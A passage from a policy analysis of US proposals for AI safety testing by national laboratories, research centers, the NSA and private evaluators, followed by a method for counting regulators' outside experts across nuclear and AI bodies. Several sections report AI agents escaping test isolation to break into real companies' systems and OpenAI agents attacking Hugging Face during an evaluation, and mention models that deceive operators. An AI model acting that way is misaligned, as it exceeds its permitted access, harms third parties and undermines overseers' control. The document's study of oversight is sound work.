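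The sponsors of the ATOMIC Act have since joined the Democrat Don Beyer in planning a broader law, the SAFE AI Act. Their outline, published on 19 November 2026, includes civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models and required safety plans (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Maloy said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The legislative text is still to come, so it is unclear whether laboratories, private firms or both would do the checking.

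### Testbeds and the lapsed bill of 2024

The TEST AI Act, which has not become law, would have NIST and the Energy Department set up a pilot testbed, a controlled environment for trying out systems and methods. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations*, the national laboratories would play a large part, and the testbed would aim to improve the standards for measuring AI systems. The nuclear equivalent is checking an accident code against an experiment. The bill would therefore improve evaluations in general but would not commit anyone to evaluating a particular model.

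The *Department of Energy AI Act*, which Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski proposed in July 2024, would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years in its original text. At least eight laboratories would have hosted AI research centers, each with $30 million a year or more, and the department would have hired and trained at least 500 new researchers.

The bill included a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks. The department would have drawn up a list of dangers, including models that generate classified information, help make weapons or malware, deceive their operators or act on their own against people's intentions. It would have consulted the NSA, the Commerce Department and other security agencies. Developers would have had no new duties. The bill reserved no money for the risk program, and the centers' purpose was to speed up the use of AI, so most of the funding would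 probably have paid for building AI rather than testing it.

A Senate committee later replaced the bill's original text, as the version printed by U.S. Congress shows. The bill never passed, and AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists it as defunct.

### Research centers as assessors

Liu's plan for the Federation of American Scientists covers only the classified cyber test under Executive Order 14409, which the NSA director controls. She wants the Defense Department to designate federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as outside assessors. Her examples are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

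These centers would assess the evaluation standards and act as intermediaries between the developers and the agencies. Federal agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision. Liu bases this arrangement on FedRAMP, a program in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model, because the order doesn't include any.

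Liu's main argument is that the centers are independent. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centers do not need money from the developers whose models they would assess. In FedRAMP, by contrast, the cloud company usually hires the assessor. Liu acknowledges that an extra step takes time and money, but she considers this manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

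The plan protects against pressure from developers much better than against pressure from the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department and sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing. If that center found a serious flaw in the NSA's benchmark, it would have to tell its own sponsor. The NRC's center in Texas had an easier position because it checked another department's application on its sponsor's behalf. A center with a civilian sponsor would be a better choice for checking the NSA if it had enough staff with security clearances.

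The American AI Security Act would concentrate even more authority in the NSA. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing their models.

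Under this bill, the testers' findings would have legal force, unlike in the four bills that rely on the Energy Department. But if the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. An NSA with too few testers would then approve models by default, so this bill depends more than the others on the reviewer having enough capable staff.

### The case for the laboratories

The best argument for the national laboratories is that some tests are impossible without them. To find out whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon, a tester asks it questions, some disguised to get past its safeguards, and judges the answers. A confident, wrong answer about a weapon design may be harmless, but a correct one could be a serious breach, and only someone with access to the classified designs can tell which it is. If the answer is correct, the record of the test may be secret, so the tester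 needs secure computers as well as a security clearance.

The weapons laboratories have some of the largest supercomputers in the world. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models on one of them, Venado, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Running a commercial model on its own machines would make it easier for a laboratory to test the model without sending secret questions to the developer.

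Gottheimer makes a similar argument for government testing in general, saying that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government. The argument is convincing for weapons but much less so for risks that don't involve classified information.

### Partners of the companies they would test

The laboratories' work with AI companies is an obvious conflict of interest. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. The next month the Energy Department signed agreements on the mission with two dozen companies and other organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By October 2026 the mission's first-year group included 297 projects, and the department had just awarded another $159 million to twelve of them, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces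 New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Most of the projects are scientific, such as work on fusion or enzyme design, and the twelve awards went to teams led by universities, laboratories and a fusion company rather than by AI developers.

The laboratories also have closer ties to industry. The tax and spending law of 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million for the laboratories and industry to create AI models together, according to CSIS. Los Alamos is in effect a customer of OpenAI. The NNSA and the laboratories built their tool for spotting nuclear misuse with Anthropic, as Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool* reports, and they would have to test some of Anthropic's models.

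The laboratories' defenders can reply that these contacts are also how testers get access to unreleased models and learn how the models work. No AI company owns a laboratory, and people who guard weapons designs have strong reasons to report a model that reveals them. I expect the pressure to come instead from the department, which is promoting AI much as it promotes nuclear power. An unwelcome report could embarrass a program the department is proud of.

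The NRC has dealt with conflicts of interest for decades, and the law it follows offers a model. Under a similar rule, a laboratory that wanted to test an AI system would disclose its other work for the developer, and the program would keep the people who did that work out of the evaluation. S. 2938 has no such rule, and adding one would be easy.

The partnerships also raise a security problem. CSIS warns that sharing data among laboratories, companies and universities gives foreign hackers more ways in. An intruder who only wanted to steal a company's AI model might seem to be spying on nuclear systems, which could provoke a much harsher response. S. 2938 would make the department a more attractive target by allowing it to collect the weights of every leading American model. The laboratories could reduce the risk by keeping weights on their isolated classified networks, or by testing models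 remotely when a test does not need the weights.

### Skills and workload

The laboratories have proven expertise in physics, chemistry and computing, but they have published little to show that they can test AI agents. Their documented AI evaluations mostly concern weapons knowledge, biology and attacks on energy systems. Testing whether an agent deceives its operator or escapes from its test environment takes different skills, which private organizations such as METR have developed over several years.

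Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that an aide to the Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee suggested dividing the work between two groups. National security experts would test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, and third-party testers might examine whether agents deceive or escape. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would have NIST set the standards for both. This division of work is the most sensible of the proposals because it is based on what each group can already do.

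One reply is that nobody has mastered testing agents yet, so the laboratories would not be far behind. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators in September that agents work so fast and produce so much that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The laboratories could learn these methods, especially if they worked with organizations like METR. But learning them takes time, and S. 2938 would allow only 90 days to set up its program.

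The laboratories are also busy with other work, including the Genesis Mission. *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that the Energy Department is using their nuclear experts and supercomputers to help speed up reactor licensing, which now has an 18-month limit. The weapons laboratories have to modernize the country's warheads, which the nominee to run the NNSA's defense programs called a priority in testimony, according to The Washington Times (2025).

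A testing program at the 17 laboratories would need people who understand both weapons and machine learning and already have a clearance. Few employees meet these requirements, and every other AI project at the laboratories needs them too. Supporters can point out that 200 testers would be only half a percent of the laboratories' scientists, engineers and researchers, who number more than 40,000 by the count in the 2024 bill, but most of them have no relevant skills.

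Laboratories take on work when a sponsor pays for it, and a steady sponsor, as the NRC has been, can pay them to train more testers. S. 2938 would assign AI evaluation to the Energy Department without providing any money, so the department would have to take testers off other work.

### Private evaluators and state laws

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 30 November Amodei proposed requiring this by law. His proposal includes independent evaluators with "employee-like access" and safety testing that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

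Until Congress passes such a law, a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Blumenthal made this point about the voluntary White House accord, which also relies on outside auditors. He said companies could stop being "morally bound", according to Krishnan.

Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each large developer. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours. This duty to report to the state, which the German TÜVs also have, makes an evaluator more than a consultant to the company. But the department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge, and only if the model posed a near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in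 damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

California has gone further than Congress. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two 2026 laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 November, advisers to Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state write baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

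State standards would matter a great deal, because an auditor can only check a company against some standard. If the company wrote that standard, a clean audit shows little more than that the company kept its own promises. California would still need officials who could tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, because a registry lists the auditors and can exclude those with obvious conflicts of interest but does not check their work.

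A federal law could also override some state rules on outside evaluation. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would in its original form bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed in November to keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one. Anthropic's draft would also override some state rules on outside evaluation. Private evaluators' work therefore depends heavily on a dispute about federal power that has little to do with how competent they are.

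### Supervising the testers

In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that involved Irregular, a private testing contractor. Such tests are supposed to have models attack practice targets in a closed environment, but mistakes in the setup let the models reach real ones.

The contractor's skill in designing attacks was not enough, because the isolation of the test also had to work. Whoever hires a contractor for such a test should have someone who can check beforehand what the model can reach. The contract should state who watches the model's actions and who has the authority to stop it. The IAEA's principle for nuclear regulators, that hiring an expert does not relieve the customer of responsibility, applies here too.

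A government that relied on contractors would need its own qualified staff to supervise them. Supervising several outside tests at once could take up a large part of the capacity of a center with around 40 employees. People who argue for using private evaluators rarely mention this demand on staff, which would also arise with a national laboratory.

In-house testing can also lead to security breaches. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to report serious incidents to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days. But according to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so a company might not have to report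 a break-in that began during a test.

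## How to count outside experts when regulators are compared

Plans to hand AI testing to laboratories, research centers and contractors seldom include an estimate of how many testers are needed. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the United States would need hundreds of full-time staff at public bodies. The estimate is based partly on staff numbers at existing regulators, so it depends on who was counted there.

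### An estimate from other industries

Stein and colleagues compared nine systems for checking risky products and companies. Eight were American, including aircraft certification, the approval of medical devices and security at nuclear plants, and the ninth was the EU's supervision of large online platforms. The researchers rated how severe and uncertain the risks were, how much it cost to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information was and how few companies dominated the market. Where the ratings were high, public bodies usually did more of the checking themselves.

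They therefore recommended that public bodies, or experts they appoint, run the AI evaluations that concern the most serious risks, require access to a model's inner workings or involve sensitive information. Private firms under public oversight could run standard benchmarks and examine a developer's management and most of its security.

Stein and colleagues estimated the necessary staff in two ways. They sent a worksheet to people who audit AI and received 11 answers, which suggested that expert red-teaming of one model could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month if the risks prove serious. They also searched American agencies' budget documents for posts assigned to audits. When a document gave one total for several duties, they usually divided it evenly among those duties. They then scaled the figures to an AI industry with $25 billion in yearly revenue.

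Their nuclear case covers only security. Of the 108 posts in an NRC budget document, they assigned 12 each to the cybersecurity program, to checks that plant workers are fit for duty, and to exercises in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. The total of 36 appears as 40 in their main table, where they scale it to between 1,250 and 2,000 people for AI. The scaling seems to contain an error. They assume a market of $0.36 billion, so 36 posts would be 100 per billion dollars, but they list 67, which fits 24 posts.

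None of the 36 works for a laboratory or a contractor. *Estimating Employment Levels and the Employment Summary (Schedule Q)* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget's instructions to agencies, limits FTEs in a federal budget to employees whom the government has appointed and supervises. Federal employees are counted at the agency where they work, even when another agency pays for them. A Sandia engineer who spends all year on the NRC's accident code MELCOR therefore adds nothing to the NRC's staff numbers.

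The aviation figure has a similar gap because Stein and colleagues counted the federal staff who oversee "designees", the private people and companies that carry out some checks on the government's behalf, but not the designees themselves. They suggested that AI testers keep a pool of accredited outside experts under framework agreements, for times when many new models appear at once. Their estimate does not cover how large the pool should be or how many permanent staff it could replace.

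### Four rules

Analysts can choose among four rules, which differ in how far they look beyond the regulator's own staff.

| Rule | Whom it includes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll count | The regulator's own staff | P |
| Dedicated-body count | Own staff, plus everyone at bodies whose main legal task is to support the regulator | P + D |
| Paid-work count | Own staff, plus the outside work done for the regulator in a year | P + H/h, or P + M/c |
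| On-call count | Own staff, plus everyone at any body that has agreed to help | P + A |

P is the regulator's own staff, D the staff of dedicated bodies, and A the staff of all bodies that have agreed to help. H is the number of hours outsiders worked for the regulator during the year, and h the number one full-time person works in a year. If outsiders worked 34,000 hours and a full-time person works 1,700, they add the equivalent of 20 full-time people.

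If only the price is known and not the hours, M is the money spent on outside work and c is the yearly cost of one outside specialist, including overheads. A regulator that paid $8 million for specialists who cost $400,000 each also adds 20 people to its count. Despite the rule's name, the regulator need not be the one who pays. For example, the state's research budget and a levy on operators paid for IRSN's work for the French regulator.

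### Converting hours and money into people

Official guidance gives two values for h. For the budget, OMB sets an FTE at 2,088 hours, which is 261 working days of eight hours, and counts paid leave as time worked. To calculate how many people a workload requires, OMB tells agencies to exclude holidays, sick leave and training, which gives a lower value. The lower value suits outside work better, because the hours that contractors report normally exclude leave.

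The US Army used the higher value. *Defense Acquisitions* (2011), from Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Army divided the hours that contractors reported for work directly on a contract by 2,088. This method counts 100 contractors who each work 1,700 hours as 81 people.

The count for GRS depends heavily on h. Its staff worked 378,000 hours for clients in 2025, which equals 181 people if h is 2,088 and 222 if h is 1,700. But GRS needed 354 employees to deliver these hours, because it also has managers, accountants and people in training. A regulator's payroll includes such people too, so a fair comparison would count all 354, or set h at about 1,070.

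Contract spending is a rougher guide to the number of outside experts. In an example GAO gives, the Defense Department assumed that 51 percent of a $400,000 engineering contract paid for direct labor and that one engineer's labor cost $131,000 a year, so the contract bought 1.6 FTEs. Dividing $131,000 by 0.51 gives a c of about $257,000 in contract spending per FTE. These rates applied in 2009, and US prices have risen by about half since then, so a comparable figure today would be about $390,000.

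The formula works well for large totals but badly for single contracts. GAO compared its estimates with the hours that Army contractors had reported. The estimate for the Army as a whole was 3 percent too low, but the estimate for one engineering services order was 115 people instead of the 264 reported. A small regulator with three or four outside contracts cannot rely on such errors to cancel out.

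The choice of c, the cost per person, can also change the total. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010), the US Air Force estimated that one large group of contracts employed 122,764 people. Using the lower cost per person in an existing Defense Department report would have raised the estimate to 238,107.

Counting money can also leave out work. Scale AI most likely covered its own costs for DualChem, the benchmark it built with CAISSI. M would then be zero, although Scale's staff did much of the work. But M is too high if the contract also pays for computing. The EU's tender for AI evaluations, worth about €3 million a year, also covers cloud services. If a specialist costs €150,000 to €300,000 a year, the tender pays for at most 10 to 20 people, in addition to the roughly 40 in the AI Office's safety unit.

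The same method gives a rough correction to Stein and colleagues' nuclear figure. In 2009 the NRC's security office had laboratory agreements worth $9.4 million. Spread over three or four years, at $257,000 per person per year, that is enough to pay for 9 to 12 people. Adding them to the 36 posts would raise the total by a quarter to a third, so leaving them out is a noticeable error, but smaller than the uncertainty in the original estimate. It would be a serious mistake to leave out such experts in a country like South Korea, where they work outside the commission.

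### Six counts compared

The table applies the four rules to the nuclear regulators described earlier and to CAISSI. An asterisk marks an estimate that is calculated from published figures but that no regulator has published or confirmed.

| Regulator or testing body | Payroll | Dedicated-body | Paid-work | On-call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, end of 2024 | 541 | 2,280–2,340* | 970–1,080* | at least 2,340* |
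| France, 1 January 2025 | 2,085 | 2,085 | about 2,085* | at least 2,085 |
| Germany, 2025 | 94–330* | 450–690* | 350–480* | tens of thousands* |
| South Korea, end of 2018 | 155 | 861 | 780–860* | at least 861 |
| NRC, 2026 | 2,802 | 2,802 plus the Texas center | 2,980–3,200* | over 42,800* |
| CAISSI, 2026 | 20–60* | 20–60* | 20–260* | over 23,500* |

For France in 2024, the dedicated-body count adds all of IRSN's roughly 1,800 employees, while the paid-work count adds only the 433 to 540 who supported the regulator. Most of IRSN's activity was research or work for others, so a strict reader could argue that supporting the regulator was not its main task and leave all 1,800 out of the dedicated-body count.

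Germany's range is wide because the states do not publish how many officials they employ for nuclear supervision. The payroll count starts from 94 federal officials. The government's estimate for the six remaining plants would add 180 to 240 people, but it includes TÜV experts. The paid-work count includes all these people, plus the 42 percent of GRS's work done for the environment ministry and two federal offices.

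The lower figure in South Korea's paid-work count leaves out 15 percent of KINS's staff, the same as the share of its budget that went to research in 2015.

The American figures are the least certain. The NRC does not publish what it now pays the national laboratories, so the paid-work count assumes that it spends $90 to $120 million a year, as its 2009 agreements suggest, at $300,000 to $500,000 per specialist. The NRC's 2,802 staff are budgeted posts, and after a net loss of about 450 people it may have had about 2,350 in May 2026. CAISSI's payroll range assumes that its budget of $10 to $15 million pays for between 20 and 60 people.

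The NRC ranks first under the first three rules, but its lead varies widely. It was more than five times the size of the French regulator of 2024 by payroll and about three times the size by paid work. Under the dedicated-body count, the two are almost equal if the NRC's probable actual staff is used instead of its budgeted posts.

The order of Germany and South Korea can change with the counting rule. Counted by payroll, Germany ranks ahead if its states employ more than 61 officials for this work, which is likely. South Korea leads clearly under the next two rules, because most of its experts work in institutes that exist for this purpose.

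CAISSI's paid-work count has the widest range relative to its size, because nobody outside knows how many hours the laboratories work for it. The count could be well below or well above the British AI Security Institute's 100 technical staff.

### The French merger as a test

Most French experts went on doing the same work after the merger of 1 January 2025, so a good measure of regulatory capacity should have barely changed that day. A large change would mean that the counting rule was measuring how the experts were organized rather than regulatory capacity.

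The payroll count rises from 541 to 2,085, so it fails this test badly. The dedicated-body count passes, as it falls by only about a tenth, mainly because some of IRSN's work went to other bodies.

The paid-work count also fails, although it looks like the most precise of the four. It roughly doubles between 2024 and 2025 because it leaves out IRSN's researchers and environmental monitors while they work for a separate institute and includes them once they are on the regulator's payroll. Applying the same list of tasks to insiders and outsiders solves this problem. A count of only the people who review safety cases, inspect plants, prepare decisions or support this work would give about 1,000 in both years, because few of them started doing different work. The researchers would form a separate total of about 700 in both years.

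Work for outside clients should be treated the same way. Durliat puts ASNR's total 2025 budget at €380 million, with about 5 percent coming from sources other than the state's contribution. If staff time is divided in the same way, roughly 100 ASNR employees work for outside clients, and an analyst who excludes IRSN's work for such clients should exclude these employees too.

### Everyone at the laboratories

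The on-call count produces absurd results for TRAINS, the taskforce through which ten national laboratories and several agencies help CAISI. The 17 national laboratories together have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. If the ten in TRAINS are of average size, they have about 23,500, and the real number is probably higher because the three large weapons laboratories are among them. The count would then give CAISI, which can afford at most 60 employees, more than eight times as many people as the NRC has posts.

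Taken literally, the rule would also include the Defense Department, which belongs to TRAINS too. The department asked for about 48,400 fewer civilian FTEs than in 2025, a cut of 5.9 percent, according to Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026). That implies about 820,000 civilian FTEs in 2025. The on-call count would treat the cut as a loss of 48,400 testers for CAISSI, although most of the people in those posts have probably never tested an AI model. South Korea, whose 861 people work full-time on nuclear safety, would rank last.

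Four of the laboratories in TRAINS also work for the NRC, so the same people would be counted as nuclear experts in one total and as AI testers in another. Adding up the government's capacity across fields would count them twice.

Experts on call still have some value, as the NRC found during the surge of reactor applications in the 2000s. But a useful figure would count named people with the right skills and clearances, and state how soon they could start and how long they could work. If all ten laboratories in TRAINS provided two people for three days a month, they would add about 3 FTEs. If each provided a full-time team of 20, they would add 200. The paid-work range for CAISI covers both cases.

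### What to separate and what to leave out

Research needs its own column, because expert bodies differ too much in how they divide their time between research and casework for a single total to be useful. Including IRSN's research raises the French paid-work count for 2024 to about 1,700 or 1,800, and including GRS's research for the environment ministry raises Germany's to between 410 and 600. Research should still be counted because later reviews depend on it, but researchers cannot all simply become reviewers when an application arrives.

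The American figures also include research. The NRC's payroll covers its research office, which accounted for about 41 percent of the value of the laboratory agreements in 2009. An analyst who leaves out IRSN's researchers therefore has to leave out the NRC's too.

Hours worked for other clients are easier to exclude if the expert body publishes its hours by client. The regulator being compared can't use them, whether the other client is a foreign regulator, a ministry or a company. Any hours that might become available in an emergency belong in the on-call figure.

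A count can include seconded staff twice, once at the body that employs them and once where they work. At the end of 2024, ASN had 57 people on loan from IRSN and other bodies. If IRSN's 1,800 employees included its people at ASN, the dedicated-body count would be up to 57 too high, an error of about 2 percent. Double-counting a few guest researchers would cause a much larger percentage error at a body the size of CAISSI. The simplest solution is to count people where they work, whoever pays them.

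Conflicts of interest remove experts from particular cases. If the NRC had begun to regulate the Energy Department in the late 1990s, the laboratories' hours would still have counted for commercial reactors but could have fallen to zero for the department's own sites. A single national total hides this difference, so analysts should subtract conflicted experts subject by subject, especially in small fields where two or three people may be the only experts.

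Counts of experts at AI laboratories and contractors will need the same correction. If a laboratory's only specialists in a subject built a safety tool with Anthropic, the laboratory has no usable capacity for testing Anthropic's models in that subject.

### How much outside work a regulator can supervise

Outside hours are much less useful to a regulator if nobody on its staff can specify or check the work. One way to include this limit in the paid-work count is to replace H/h with the smaller of H/h and k × s, where s is the number of the regulator's own specialists who can supervise outside work and k is the number of outside FTEs each can supervise. If CAISI had 10 such specialists and each could supervise 5 outside FTEs, it could use at most 50, even if a laboratory supplied a team of 200.

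Official audits support the idea of a limit but do not give a value for k. In 1979, *NRC's Use of Consultants, Contractors, and the National Laboratories* described the NRC's contract monitoring as apparently weak. GAO found that Army officials overseeing contracts were not responsible for checking the hours that contractors reported, partly because they could not see the hours on fixed-price work. These officials therefore could not have given a reliable count of the people working for them.

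Outside work per employee gives a first impression of how close a regulator may be to its limit. By the estimates above, the NRC has about one outside FTE for every 7 to 16 of its own staff. France had roughly one per employee in 2024, and South Korea had 4 to 4.5 for each commission employee.

The South Korean ratio indicates how few people at the commission could question a conclusion from KINS. It does not mean that most of KINS's work is useless. KINS has its own managers, written standards and legal duties, so it needs much less day-to-day supervision than a contractor hired for one test. An appropriate k would be higher for an established institute and lower for a new company.

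Under a related OMB rule, an agency should not convert its employees' work to contracts unless it keeps enough internal capability to control its mission and operations. OMB sets no number for this either, and it leaves the decision to the agency that wants to convert the work. General cuts can also remove supervisory staff. Inside Government Contracts points out that GAO's 2026 report on the Defense Department's civilian workforce covers the agencies that administer and audit the department's contracts.

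### Does counting contractors favor weak regulators?

Critics can object that counting outside experts hides the loss of a regulator's own staff. Suppose the NRC replaced the 451 people it lost with laboratory staff. At $390,000 per person, this would cost about $176 million a year, a fifth of its budget request for 2027. The paid-work count would return to its old level, but the NRC would have fewer people who could notice a missing analysis, and the laboratories' work would be easier to cancel.

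This is a good reason not to publish the combined total alone. It is a weaker reason to count only the payroll, because that count rises when a government absorbs an institute, as the French case shows. A payroll count also wouldn't distinguish an AI center supported by ten active laboratories from one supported by none.

The supervision limit resolves most of the objection. Suppose a regulator has 100 reviewers of its own and 100 outside, and each of its own reviewers can supervise one outsider (k = 1). Its capacity is 200. If it replaces half of its own reviewers with contractors, it has 50 inside and 150 outside. The ordinary paid-work count is still 200, but the regulator can supervise only 50 of the outsiders, so its capacity under the limit falls to 100. These numbers are invented, and the drop would be smaller with a higher k, but with any realistic k, a regulator that kept dismissing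 the people who check the work would eventually have a lower measured capacity.

The paid-work count is therefore the best of the four, provided that analysts apply the same list of tasks inside and outside the regulator, set a supervision limit and report the payroll next to the result. Where nobody publishes hours, analysts can reasonably use the dedicated-body count for institutes like KINS, which do little besides regulatory work. That count works badly for the German TÜVs, which do much of the work on site but exist mainly for other purposes.

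### The data a fair comparison needs

The United States has tried to collect some of this. A 2010 law required civilian agencies to list their service contracts every year, with the number of contractor employees in FTEs. *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Service Contracts Reporting Requirements* (2011), a proposed rule published in the Federal Register, would have companies report the hours they and their direct subcontractors had worked, and the government's system would convert them into FTEs. The requirement later became part of the procurement regulations.

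Agencies were slow to report contractor staff numbers. For 2011, OMB told the 49 agencies concerned to postpone reporting them because the information was not readily available, according to GAO. The advocacy group POGO, which published *Feds vs Contractors*, complained that only the Defense Department's lists gave both the cost and the number of contractor staff. Even those lists had large gaps at first. The Army's list for 2008 had no staff numbers for 88 percent of its contracts because the contractors had not entered them.

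For nuclear regulators and AI testers, a fair comparison would need at least the following.

| Figure needed | Where it exists | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's own staff, divided into casework, inspection, research and administration | Partly in France and at the NRC | German states, CAISSI |
| Hours that outsiders worked for the regulator, by subject | GRS publishes total client hours | TÜVs, US national laboratories, contractors for CAISSI and the EU |
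| Share of an expert body's time spent on other clients | IRSN and GRS, roughly | US national laboratories |
| Own specialists who can supervise outside work | No published figure | All six rows of the comparison |
| Experts whom a conflict of interest would exclude, by subject | The NRC's survey of 1998–99 | Everywhere else, including AI testing |

The hours would be the most valuable addition, and collecting them need not take long. The estimate in the American proposal was that each contractor would spend about two hours a year on its report. Even if a laboratory's report took ten times as long, the ten laboratories in TRAINS would need a total of only about 200 hours a year to report publicly how much AI testing they do.
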